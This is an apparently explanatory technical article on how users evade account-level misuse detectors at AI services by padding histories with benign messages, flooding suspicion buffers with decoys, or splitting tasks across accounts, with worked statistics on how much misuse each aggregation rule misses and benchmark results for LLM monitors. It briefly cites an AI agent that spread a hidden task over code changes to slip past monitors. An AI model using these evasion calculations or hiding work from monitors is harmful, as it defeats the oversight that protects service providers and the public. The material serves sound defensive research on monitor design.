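# How users game account-level misuse detectors by padding their history or splitting work across accounts

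## What is an account-level misuse detector, and what can users change?

An account-level misuse detector judges an account on an online service by its accumulated activity. Banks use such detectors on payments, email providers on senders, social platforms on posts, and AI companies on users' requests and models' answers. A message-level detector judges each message or conversation separately. The AI services described below use both, and the account-level detector takes the message-level detector's scores as input.

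A user who knows this can add harmless activity, so that the misuse becomes a small part of the record, or spread the work over several accounts, so that no single record contains much of it. How well either tactic works depends on how the detector classifies an account.

### From message to verdict

A hypothetical account sends an AI service two hundred messages in a month. Most are about a web shop the user is building, and twelve are about getting into other people's servers.

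A program called a classifier first labels each message and answer with a type of harm and a degree of severity or confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes two tiers. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry. A slower reasoning model then places that content in a taxonomy of threats and blocks high-risk answers. The shop messages would stop at the first tier, while the other twelve would go on to the second, which might block the answers to two of them.

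Services differ in what they keep afterwards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes the detector on Amazon's platform for renting models from several developers. The detector stores no prompts or answers, involves no human reader, and looks for recurring behaviour only in the classifier results. If a service also keeps the text, a reviewer can read the twelve messages in order and may catch one that the classifier misjudged in week one. That error can't be corrected later if the service keeps only the scores.

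The aggregation rule turns message scores into one verdict on the account. Companies seldom publish their rules, but *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) describes one for a Microsoft tool that lets business customers monitor their own users. The tool gives each user a weighted combination of all the classifier results, across all categories of harm, and flags either everyone above a threshold or the N users with the highest scores. With a threshold, the number of flagged accounts grows with traffic. A top-N list keeps the reviewers' workload fixed, but whether an account is flagged then depends partly on other users' scores. For the abuse monitoring it runs itself, Microsoft lists the factors but not their weights: how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether there is a trend, and whether the conduct looks intentional, as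 with recurring jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules).

Providers usually review an account that crosses the threshold before they punish it. At Microsoft, an automated reviewer checks the flagged material first, and an employee may step in if the automated reviewer is not confident enough. Microsoft then emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspension. OpenAI lists a longer range of responses: extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for a vetted-access programme, loss of the most sensitive capabilities, suspension, and a ban. Its model also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so the same request can be answered on one account and refused on another.

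### Why services look beyond single messages

The most discussed reason to use an account-level detector is decomposition, which means breaking a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) formally define it as a user with a harmful intent *h* sending a sequence of requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though no single request does. In the test cases they built on, *k* runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. A better message-level detector does not solve this, because by construction each message is harmless by itself and the evidence of misuse is in the combination.

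Repetition is another reason to look at the whole account. A refused request does little harm by itself, and a message-level detector treats the twentieth refused attempt like the first. But twenty attempts in an account's history are stronger evidence of intent than one. OpenAI names repeated attempts at chaining exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws) as grounds for action against an account.

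Serious misuse also tends to take many messages. In the safety document for its GPT-5.6 models of July 2026, OpenAI argued that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", so it worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer of defence. A detector that misses most individual messages still has many chances to catch a long campaign, provided the campaign stays in one record. But it also has many chances to wrongly flag an innocent heavy user.

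Some requests can't be judged without their context. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an account whose owner had Claude, the company's model, rewrite a scraping toolkit and improve a user interface, which many programmers ask for. Anthropic banned the account because the activity as a whole served to break into other people's security cameras.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

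OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* is one of the more concrete public descriptions of an account-level detector. It covers API use of models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity capability. The API is the interface other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

OpenAI's system monitors traffic for suspicious cybersecurity activity. When the activity passes "defined thresholds", the customer may temporarily lose access to these models, and further requests return an error. OpenAI gives no figures for the thresholds. It says that it is still calibrating the system and that legitimate security research will occasionally trigger it.

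An API customer partly decides what counts as "the account". It may serve thousands of people through one organisational account, and OpenAI can't directly see who they are. The customer can attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then cut off that one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, all the customer's users share a single record, and OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation.

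Some organisations have a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their data. The thresholds apply to them too, but OpenAI adds checks on individual requests, which can stop an answer while it is still arriving. OpenAI does not explain why it adds these checks, but it is probably because it cannot review these organisations' past requests and so has to decide more at the time of each request.

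The revocation appears to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" to contact support. Its separate checks on hazardous biology and chemistry are harsher. OpenAI says an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. If OpenAI is nearly certain that a user committed a violation, it blocks that user's identifier entirely, and it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". OpenAI warns, temporarily suspends or closes ordinary accounts, and each notice includes a link to appeal.

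### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Four quantities are useful for evaluating a detector. Recall is the share of misuse that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the service. The base rate is the share of all accounts that misuse the service, and improving the detector doesn't change it because it is a property of the population.

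Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and the owners of 100 of them misuse it, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 80 of those 100 accounts. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 innocent accounts. Only 80 of the roughly 10,080 flagged accounts involve misuse, so the detector's precision is about 0.8%.

The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, includes under the name "base-rate fallacy", is:

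precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When misuse is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the example, raising recall from 80% to 100% would lift precision only to about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to about 7%.

Tests of detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, AI agents hijacked by an outsider's hidden instructions. One detector in the study ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. Yet when attacks made up 2% of runs, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, about twelve false alerts for each true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of alerts were correct. Precision also depended on the type of harmless runs. With attacks at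 2%, it was 11.7% against ordinary runs and 3.9% against runs chosen to resemble attacks. A service with many security professionals among its customers should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

Low precision is one reason for the review stage. If a second check with the same 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate looked only at the 10,080 flagged accounts, it would flag 64 real cases and about 100 innocent ones. Precision would rise to 39%, but overall recall would fall to 64%. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice they use the same messages, so whatever causes an error in the first may well cause one in the second.

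For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its monitor had a recall of 80.6% on cybersecurity and 94.8% on biology, on a deliberately difficult test set, but gave no false-positive rate alongside these figures. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, capped at 10% of harmless conversations. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a service that accepted the same rate across a million accounts would flag about 100,000 innocent customers.

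### What a user can change

An informed user controls much of what goes into the account's record. The user chooses what else to do on the account besides the misuse, when and how fast to do it, and, within limits, how many accounts to hold.

Other traces are harder for users to change. Classifiers score the model's answers as well as the requests, and although a user can reword a request in many ways, the answer has to contain something useful for the user's purpose. Decomposition weakens this check too, since each partial answer can look innocent. Varying payment details and devices takes money or effort. OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'* mentions logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in use and unusually many simultaneous sessions. Those alerts mainly protect account holders, but similar traces can help with linking, or inferring that several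 accounts belong to one actor or operation. For people who reach a model through another company's product, what they can change depends largely on that company. OpenAI asks its API customers to stop blocked users from opening a new account, because a new account would normally bring a new identifier.

Padding is adding harmless activity to an account to change how a detector judges it. The misuse then makes up a smaller share of the record. In the imaginary account, the twelve misuse messages are 6% of the original two hundred, but only 1% after the user sends a thousand more messages about the web shop. Whether this helps the user depends on the aggregation rule, because padding lowers the share of misuse but not the count. Microsoft's dashboard for its customers shows both the ratio and the count of abusive requests for each flagged user. Padding can also make the misuse harder for a human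 or machine reader to find, since the twelve messages are now among twelve hundred.

Splitting is spreading one piece of work over several accounts. The messages stay the same, but no account has a record of the whole campaign, which account-level detection relies on. Splitting differs from decomposition, which breaks a task into smaller pieces, though people often confuse the two. A spammer who sends the same advertisement from fifty accounts is splitting without decomposing, and someone who feeds a harmful task piece by piece into one long conversation is decomposing without splitting. A user who does both leaves the least evidence, since no single message or account looks bad. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that monitors which score one conversation at a time cannot, by design, detect such work. Extra accounts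 take money or effort to obtain, though, and identity checks make them harder to get.

Neither padding nor splitting leaves a distinctive mark. Padding produces a record with a little sensitive material among a lot of harmless material. So does ordinary use by a security consultant who also plans holidays and writes invoices on the service, a family that shares a login, or a company that sends all its staff's traffic without safety identifiers. Splitting looks like one person with separate work and home accounts, or several strangers with similar jobs. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the same visible requests can come from one actor who pools the answers or from several users who have never met. Even the individual requests may not help distinguish misuse from ordinary use. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that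 OpenAI's own examples of activity that could be innocent or abusive depending on context were translating texts, modifying code and creating a website.

Gaming and mixed use differ in intent, which the service has to infer. That inference is risky because padding is rare. If one account in a thousand mixes security questions with other topics for legitimate reasons, the service in the example has a thousand such accounts, and at most a hundred whose owners are padding. A rule that flagged accounts for the mixture alone would mostly flag legitimate users.

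## How does added benign activity change a detector's verdict?

Padding can lower an account's score, push the evidence out of the detector's memory, or leave the score unchanged but surround it with noise, depending on the aggregation rule. Some rules prevent all three effects, but they flag more innocent heavy users.

To illustrate all the rules, suppose a message-level detector gives every message a suspicion score. Scores for harmless messages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful messages have the same spread but a mean of 2, so the two groups overlap, though a typical harmful message scores higher than about 98% of harmless ones. The user sends 20 harmful messages, out of 40 total in the short version of the account and 1,000 in the padded version. The scores are independent of each other, which is a generous assumption.

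### Averages and shares

The harmful messages add 20 × 2 = 40 points to the account's expected total. The expected average is therefore 40/40 = 1 in the short account, but padding lowers it to 40/1,000 = 0.04, an effect called dilution. Suppose the service flags every account with an average above 0.21, which about 9.5% of innocent 40-message accounts exceed by chance. The short account is far above this cut-off. The padded account will almost never cross it, because its expected average is far lower and an average over 1,000 messages has a standard deviation of only 0.03.

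The share of flagged messages also falls when the account is padded. If the message-level detector flags every message that scores above 2.5, it flags about 31% of harmful messages and 0.6% of harmless ones. The flagged share is then about 16% in the short account and 1.2% in the padded one. A reviewer who looked only at shares would see little unusual in the padded account.

### Sums

In this example, padding adds noise without changing the expected sum, since harmless messages score 0 on average. The sum of *n* independent scores, each with standard deviation 1, has a standard deviation of √*n*. The 40 extra points therefore put the short account 40/√40 ≈ 6.3 standard deviations above normal, but the padded one only 40/√1,000 ≈ 1.3.

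The catch rate depends on the cut-off the service chooses. A cut-off 1.31 standard deviations above the mean for innocent 1,000-message accounts flags 9.5% of them. The padded account's sum is centred 1.26 standard deviations above that mean, so it exceeds the cut-off about 48% of the time. An average gives the same 48% if the service sets a separate cut-off for 1,000-message accounts, because the average is the sum divided by a known number.

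Added benign activity can also lower a summed score. In *More Is Never Less*, a study of malware detectors, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) show that many standard classifiers in effect add up learned weights, some of them negative, so added benign features can cancel malicious evidence. An account-level rule has the same weakness if it subtracts points for good behaviour. At 0.05 points for each of the 960 added messages, it would subtract 48 points, more than the misuse contributed.

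### Maximum

The maximum rule judges an account by its most suspicious message. About one harmless message in 10,000 scores above 3.72. With that as the cut-off, the calculation for 1,000 messages is:

- An innocent account has at least one message above the cut-off with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.
- A single harmful message exceeds it with probability 4.3%, since 3.72 is 1.72 standard deviations above the harmful mean.
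- All 20 harmful messages stay below it with probability 0.957²⁰ ≈ 0.42, and all 980 harmless ones with probability 0.9999⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.91.
- The detector therefore misses the padded account with probability 0.42 × 0.91 ≈ 0.38, and catches it about 62% of the time.

The maximum does better than the average here at the same false-positive rate of 9.5%, but that rate is much too high for a real service. At a 1% false-positive rate, the sum catches about 14% of padded accounts and the maximum about 22%.

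The detector's verdict depends a lot on the cut-off, as the table shows. In the two middle columns, the service applies one cut-off to all accounts, set to flag 9.5% of innocent 40-message accounts. In the last column, it uses a separate cut-off for 1,000-message accounts, set to flag 9.5% of the innocent ones.

| Rule | Innocent 1,000-message accounts flagged, common cut-off | Padded accounts flagged, common cut-off | Padded accounts flagged, separate cut-off |
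|---|---|---|---|
| Average | almost none | almost none | 48% |
| Sum | 40% | 84% | 48% |
| Maximum | 92% | over 99% | 62% |

With a common cut-off, an average favours heavy users whether or not they are innocent, while a maximum flags nearly all of them.

The maximum depends on at least one harmful message standing out. Suppose the user instead sent 200 harmful messages with a mean score of only 0.2, as might happen after decomposition. The expected sum is still 40, so the sum still catches 48% of the 1,000-message accounts. The maximum catches only about 12%, barely more than its false-positive rate.

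### Rolling windows and top-m buffers

Some detectors keep only a rolling window of the most recent messages, so padding can push out the evidence of misuse. If the window holds 100 messages and the service checks it only occasionally, a user can remove all the evidence by sending 100 harmless messages after the misuse and before the next check.

Checking every window as it fills helps, but the catch rate then depends on the timing of the misuse. Of these rules, a window is the best at catching a burst but among the worst at catching slow misuse. For example, a detector might check ten successive blocks of 100 messages and raise an alarm if a block's sum passes a cut-off that an innocent block exceeds 1% of the time. An innocent account then has about a 9.6% chance of at least one alarm. If all 20 harmful messages fall in one block, they raise its sum by four standard deviations, and the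 detector catches the account about 96% of the time. If padding spreads them out at two per block, each block's sum rises by only 0.4 standard deviations, and the catch rate falls to about 24%.

A top-m buffer keeps the *m* most suspicious messages, whenever they arrived. Ordinary padding can fill part of it because some harmless messages score high by chance. With *m* = 20, the buffer holds about 17 of the harmful messages in the short account. In the padded account it holds about eight, and harmless messages fill the rest.

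In decoy flooding, the user deliberately fills the buffer with uninformative messages. If 20 of these each scored above 4, on average fewer than one of the harmful messages would remain. Whether this helps the user depends on how the service uses the buffer. If the service adds up the stored scores to reach a verdict, decoys can only raise the total and make the account look worse. But if a reviewer or a language model reassesses the stored messages, the decoys may look innocent, and the revealing messages are gone. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found that harmless sessions diluted the signal in a detector with a compressed memory, and that strategic duplicates pushed stages of the attack out of the buffer.

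### A union of capabilities

Isak and Dressman propose a detector, Magnet, that instead records which components of an attack a user has obtained, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. Experts list the possible components in advance and group them by type of attack. Magnet represents each session as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit per component, and merges the rows with a bitwise OR, so a component counts as obtained if any session produced it. It flags the user once they hold a set fraction of the components for any one attack.

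Harmless and duplicate sessions add nothing to this record, which has no average to dilute and no limited buffer to flood. The rule is also better suited to detecting decomposed attacks than a maximum is, because no single component has to look harmful. But it only covers attacks that the experts thought of, and it was tested on the assumption that each user keeps to one account.

Innocent users also accumulate components on their records. Suppose an attack has five components, the detector flags anyone with at least three, and each harmless message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding any given component, through an error or legitimate use. If these events are independent, the detector flags about 0.06% of innocent users after 40 messages and about 74% after 1,000. The real chance per message could be much lower, but components are never removed from the record, so the chance of a false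 flag still rises as a user sends more messages.

### Monotone rules

The maximum and the union are monotone rules, which means added activity can never lower the score. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives the formal condition for malware: *x* ≤ *x*′ implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′), where *x* and *x*′ are lists of feature values and *f* is the classifier's score. For an account, *x*′ is the same history with more messages added. A count of flagged messages and a sum of non-negative message scores are also monotone, but averages, shares and rolling windows are not.

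Under a monotone rule, adding activity to a history never lowers its score. If the harmful messages alone put the score above a fixed cut-off, every longer history that contains them is above it too, so padding fails even for a user who knows the rule exactly. The converse is roughly true. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), any classifier that is robust to such additions can be rewritten as a monotone one, given suitable processing of its inputs. A service that wants complete protection against padding will therefore end up with a monotone rule in some form.

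A detector that uses an account's maximum message score is more likely to wrongly flag innocent users who send many messages. With a fixed cut-off of 3.72, it flags 0.4% of innocent accounts after 40 messages, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. As long as every harmless message has some small chance of exceeding the cut-off, a long enough history will include one that does.

Monotone detectors are also less accurate, because nothing harmless can count in the user's favour. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone malware detector that lost about 13% of its detection rate because of this restriction. Their own design reduces the loss by letting the early stages of the model interpret each feature freely and making only the final combination monotone. An account-level system could similarly let the message-level detector use whatever context makes its scores more accurate, and restrict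 only the rule that aggregates those scores.

A service could protect heavy users by raising the cut-off as the history grows, but then the rule as a whole is no longer monotone. In the example, the maximum's cut-off would have to rise from 2.81 at 40 messages to 3.72 at 1,000, so a message that scores 3 would trigger a flag in a short history but not in a long one. Letting old evidence expire has the same problem, since it turns the record into a rolling window. With the scores in the example, I don't see how a service could keep padding from helping somewhat without making innocent users more likely to be flagged the more they use the service.

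### The square-root law

How much misuse can padding hide from a detector that sums weak signals? Let *k* be the number of harmful messages, *μ* their mean score and *n* the total number of messages. The misuse raises the sum by *kμ*, and the noise is √*n*, so the account stands

*d* = *kμ*/√*n*

standard deviations above normal. If the cut-off is at *z* standard deviations, recall is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z* − *d*. At *d* = 0 that is just the false-positive rate, and the detector does no better than chance.

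To keep *d* at or below a chosen level, the user can send at most *k* = *d*√*n*/*μ* harmful messages. With *μ* = 2 and *d* = 1, where the detector in the example would catch about 38% of accounts, the limit is 16 harmful messages in 1,000, 50 in 10,000 and 500 in a million. This limit grows with total activity but shrinks as a share of it, from 1.6% to 0.05%. Hiding twice as many harmful messages takes four times the activity, so at this level hiding 20 takes a history of 1,600 messages and hiding 40 takes 6,400.

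The result comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocuous files. Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, imagines a criminal who hides data across many pictures on a computer, and an investigator whose detector is too weak to judge any one picture reliably. Ker analysed three ways of pooling the evidence: counting positive readings, averaging the readings, and a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit each hypothesis. The three methods differ in how fast evidence builds up, but under each of them, a criminal who wants to keep the risk of detection fixed can increase the total hidden data only with the square root of the number of pictures, provided the detector's errors are well behaved.

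In a later dissertation, Filler gives a short proof that covers every possible detector. Normal data are random bits that equal 1 with probability *p*, and the sender replaces a share *β* of them with bits that equal 1 with probability *q*. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how well an observer could tell two distributions apart, is then approximately

*nβ*²(*p* − *q*)² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)).

Because *β* is squared, the expression goes to zero if *β* shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, and no detector can then do better than guess in the long run. If *β* shrinks more slowly, a detector that just counts the ones eventually makes almost no errors. The number of altered bits, *βn*, can therefore grow only about as fast as √*n*. Filler also reports that in a test on JPEG images, the payload that gave a fixed detection error grew with image size to the power of about 0.53, close to the predicted 0.5.

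*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved the same law for radio. A sender who hides a signal in background noise can transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* over *n* uses of the channel. A sender who tries to transmit more either gets caught or can't be understood. The listener can enforce this limit just by measuring average power.

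### When the law fails

The square root law can hold even when scores aren't independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved it for data in which each item depends on the one before it. But accounts have a worse kind of dependence, because the same person writes all the messages. If every pair of scores in an account had a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the sum of 1,000 scores would rise from 32 to about 105, and the padded account would be only 0.4 standard deviations above normal instead of 1.3. In long histories, the noise and the amount of misuse it could hide would both grow almost in proportion to *n*.

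A related assumption is that the detector knows what is normal for this user. Ker found that a small bias in the readings on ordinary pictures caused a great many false positives in the pooled detectors, because the bias looked like a little hidden data in every picture. In the example, a user whose harmless messages score 0.04 higher than other people's accumulates 40 extra points over 1,000 messages, the same number that the 20 harmful messages add. The sum would flag this innocent user 48% of the time, while the maximum would flag them about 11% of the time, hardly more often than anyone else.

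Very large errors can also weaken the detector. Extreme readings were so common in Ker's image detector that their variance was probably infinite. If the detector averaged such readings, the amount of data someone could hide undetected could grow faster than the square root of the number of images.

The sender may also be able to imitate normal traffic perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that if some mixture of signals produces exactly the same output as silence, the amount that can be hidden grows in proportion to *n*. The equivalent for an account would be a task split into parts that score just like ordinary messages, in which case no aggregation rule could detect the misuse from those scores.

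A single unmistakable message is an exception to the law in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues point out that if a signal can produce an output that never occurs in silence, the relative entropy is infinite, so a sender who wants to stay hidden must never use that signal. Filler's analysis excludes *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 for the same reason, since a single bit of the wrong kind would reveal the sender. In the example, only about one harmless message in a billion scores above 6. A message that scores 6 adds only 0.2 standard deviations to the sum of 1,000, but it is far above the cut-off for the maximum, even with more padding. This is a strong argument for using a maximum alongside a sum. However, the message has to be unmistakable in the service's real traffic, which may include messages from malware analysts.

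### A few harmful messages among many

The sum weights every message equally, although most of the evidence is in the high scores. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies the best any rule can do when only a small fraction of scores come from a shifted distribution. It writes that fraction as *n*^(−*β*), where *β* is now an exponent between ½ and 1, and the shift as *μ* = √(2*r* ln *n*). A larger *β* means rarer misuse, and a larger *r* means stronger evidence.

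For each *β* there is a detection boundary. As *n* grows, detection becomes certain if *r* is above the boundary and impossible if it is below:

- for *β* up to ¾, the boundary is *r* = *β* − ½;
- for larger *β*, it is *r* = (1 − √(1 − *β*))².

The second formula gives the maximum's boundary over the whole range, so the maximum is as good as any rule when misuse is very rare but worse than the best rule when misuse is more common. Fisher's method, a classical way of summing evidence across tests, fails in the limit throughout this range, where there are fewer than √*n* harmful messages. The padded account has *β* ≈ 0.57 and *r* ≈ 0.29. At that *β*, *r* is above the boundary for both the best rule (0.07) and the maximum (0.12), so both would succeed in the limit.

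Donoho and Jin recommend a rule called higher criticism, which builds on an example the statistician John Tukey used in class. A psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism compares the observed and expected counts at many significance levels and keeps the largest excess. It reaches the optimal boundary even when the rarity and strength of the misuse are unknown. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the result well beyond normal distributions.

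Even a single comparison of this kind helps in the example. An innocent 1,000-message account has about 6 messages scoring above 2.5, and the padded account has about 12. Flagging accounts with ten or more such messages catches about 80% of padded accounts and flags about 10% of innocent ones. At nearly the same false-positive rate, the maximum catches 62% and the average 48%. The 80% figure is somewhat optimistic, since I chose 2.5 knowing where the harmful scores lie. Higher criticism has to search for the right level, and each level it tries adds a chance of a false alarm. Added benign messages can also dilute it, because it compares the number of high scores with the number expected in a history of that length.

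The boundaries apply to very long histories, and real accounts may be too short for them to be much of a guide. Donoho and Jin calculated one case, with *β* = ½ and *r* = 0.05, where misuse is detectable in theory, but the expected signal is below the approximate cut-off even with ten billion observations.

Improving the message scores may help more than improving the rule that combines them. If the harmful messages had a mean score of 3 instead of 2, averaging the scores would catch about 72% of the padded accounts and taking the maximum would catch over 99%, with each rule still flagging 9.5% of innocent accounts.

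## How well do AI monitors find misuse in a padded history?

The calculations above treat each message as a number. A language model monitor reads the messages themselves, so it may notice how they fit together, but it may also lose track of them in a long history. Three studies have tested this with simulated users. They differ mainly in whether the monitor reads the latest messages, the whole history, a selection of the most suspicious messages, or a running inventory of what the user has obtained.

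### The latest messages or the most suspicious ones

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, simulated users who had each sent between 10 and 400 prompts. Harmless users sent only harmless prompts. Each prompt from a harmful user had some probability of being harmful, which the researchers lowered to simulate heavier padding. The harmful prompts were fragments of dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer. The harmless prompts also covered sensitive subjects, because they were fragments of questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge whose questions the same models almost always answer.

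The simplest monitor read a rolling window of each user's latest prompts, which held fewer than 100 because of the classifier's input limit. It worked well when about half of a user's prompts were harmful, but failed when the user mixed in many harmless ones, which pushed the harmful prompts out of the window.

The researchers then tried a top-m buffer, which kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts. They trained Llama Guard 3, a small open safety classifier, on examples of the same kind of attack and used it to score every prompt. Each time a new prompt arrived, a language model read the whole buffer and labelled the user harmful or harmless.

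Brown and colleagues report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard also reading the buffer, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. The same classifier chose the 30 prompts in both cases, so the bigger gain probably comes from the larger model being better at reading them together. The comparison is a bit loose, though, because the 0.76 matches the classifier's result on single prompts, and users should be easier to tell apart than prompts because there is more evidence on each user.

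A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 1%, if users' scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example. Brown and colleagues found that padding could still raise the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier they tested. As the harmful share of a user's prompts falls, the user looks more like a harmless one, so the service has to lower its cut-off to keep catching the same number of harmful users, and it then flags more harmless ones.

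The weak point is the scoring of single prompts. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to harmful prompts scoring, on average, one standard deviation above harmless ones, half the gap in the earlier example. Suppose a user has sent 400 prompts, 20 of them harmful. With scores that weak, about 6 of the 30 prompts in the buffer would be harmful. That is much better than the one or two in a random sample, but the model reading the buffer still has to recognise a plan from six fragments mixed in with 24 harmless prompts.

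Adding up the same classifier scores takes less compute and might work about as well. If the classifier's errors are independent, which is an optimistic assumption, the sum would rank a user who sent 20 harmful prompts out of 200 above a harmless user about 84% of the time. None of the three studies reports a result for this obvious baseline or for a plain count.

### Reading everything

Newer models can read far more than 100 prompts, so a service could give the monitor the full history. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this on a benchmark, CSTM-Bench. Each of its two versions has 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless histories, and 14 harmless histories that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals. Each scenario is a series of messages to an AI agent with a narrow job, such as customer support or code review. The attack scenarios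 contain 22 to 40 messages, nearly all in separate sessions, and roughly one in six belongs to the attack. The messages themselves are also padded, with harmless text around the part that matters.

In the harder version, another model reworded the attack messages to make each session look acceptable by itself. The model fully succeeded at this for 12 of the 26 attacks. The harmless messages are the same in both versions.

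Azarafrooz gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 three separate views of each scenario: one session at a time, the full log in order, or a memory with room for the 50 most suspicious messages.

| What the model read | Attacks found, easier version | Attacks found, harder version | Ordinary harmless histories flagged | Attack-like harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
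| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading one session at a time caught every misuse scenario, but it also raised false alarms on 12 of the 28 harmless histories. The monitor used a maximum rule, flagging a scenario if it flagged any session in it. Such a rule tends to produce many false alarms because each session is another chance for one.

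The model had strictly more information when it read the full log, but it missed three attacks in the easier version and six in the harder one that it had caught from single sessions. Even the longest log took up only about 15% of what the model can read at once, so it had not run out of room. Azarafrooz concludes that the attack got lost among the harmless messages. That is plausible, but the single-session monitor was also more likely to flag anything at all, which may explain part of the gap.

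Both versions have the same amount of padding, so the drop from 23 attacks to 13 comes from the rewording. It shows that a monitor with the complete history can still accept a harmless-looking account of what the user is doing, but it is little evidence of how padding affects detection.

An experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), cited by Pramod and colleagues, also suggests that more history is not enough. In it, an AI agent spread a hidden task over many code changes. Monitors given only more history missed the task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

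How well a monitor handles long histories also depends on the model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the relevant detail in the middle, surrounded by ordinary work. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, but no individual model did. These results are a good reason for a service to test its own monitor on histories as long as its customers' are, although the paper did not test for misuse across an account.

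### What the 50-item memory actually did

The memory was the only view that held up reasonably well in both versions. It had 50 places and an attack scenario had at most 40 messages, so it can never have filled up. Its performance therefore can't be explained by a small buffer forcing out the padding, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when the monitor has to discard evidence.

The improvement must have come from an earlier step or from the model's instructions. Before storing a message, the system compared it with examples of acceptable requests for that agent's job and ignored it if it looked normal. The monitor then read the remaining messages, starting with the most unusual. Its prompt also differed from the one used for the full log, and Azarafrooz lists the effect of that prompt as an open question.

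This kind of filter depends on the agent having a narrow job, such as customer support, where a request to read a password file is unusual. People ask a general-purpose assistant about all kinds of things, so I expect the filter to work less well for an ordinary account on an AI service.

The test also included only 26 attacks, so the recall estimates are imprecise. In the harder version, the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 86% for the memory and 32% to 68% for the full log. Comparing the two attack by attack is fairer, since both monitors faced the same attacks. The memory caught seven that the full log missed, and the full log caught one that the memory missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The memory is therefore probably better on these scenarios, but results from a few more attacks could change that conclusion.

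The model that judged the scenarios and the one that reworded the attacks are both Anthropic Claude models. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, which publishes a plugin with a similar memory, and so has an interest in the result. The scenarios are public, so others can rerun them, but the code for the memory did not come with the paper.

### An inventory of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their own detector, Magnet, records the components of an attack that a user has obtained. The second assesses each session separately. The third, which they call a compression detector, keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attack components.

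Their headline measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

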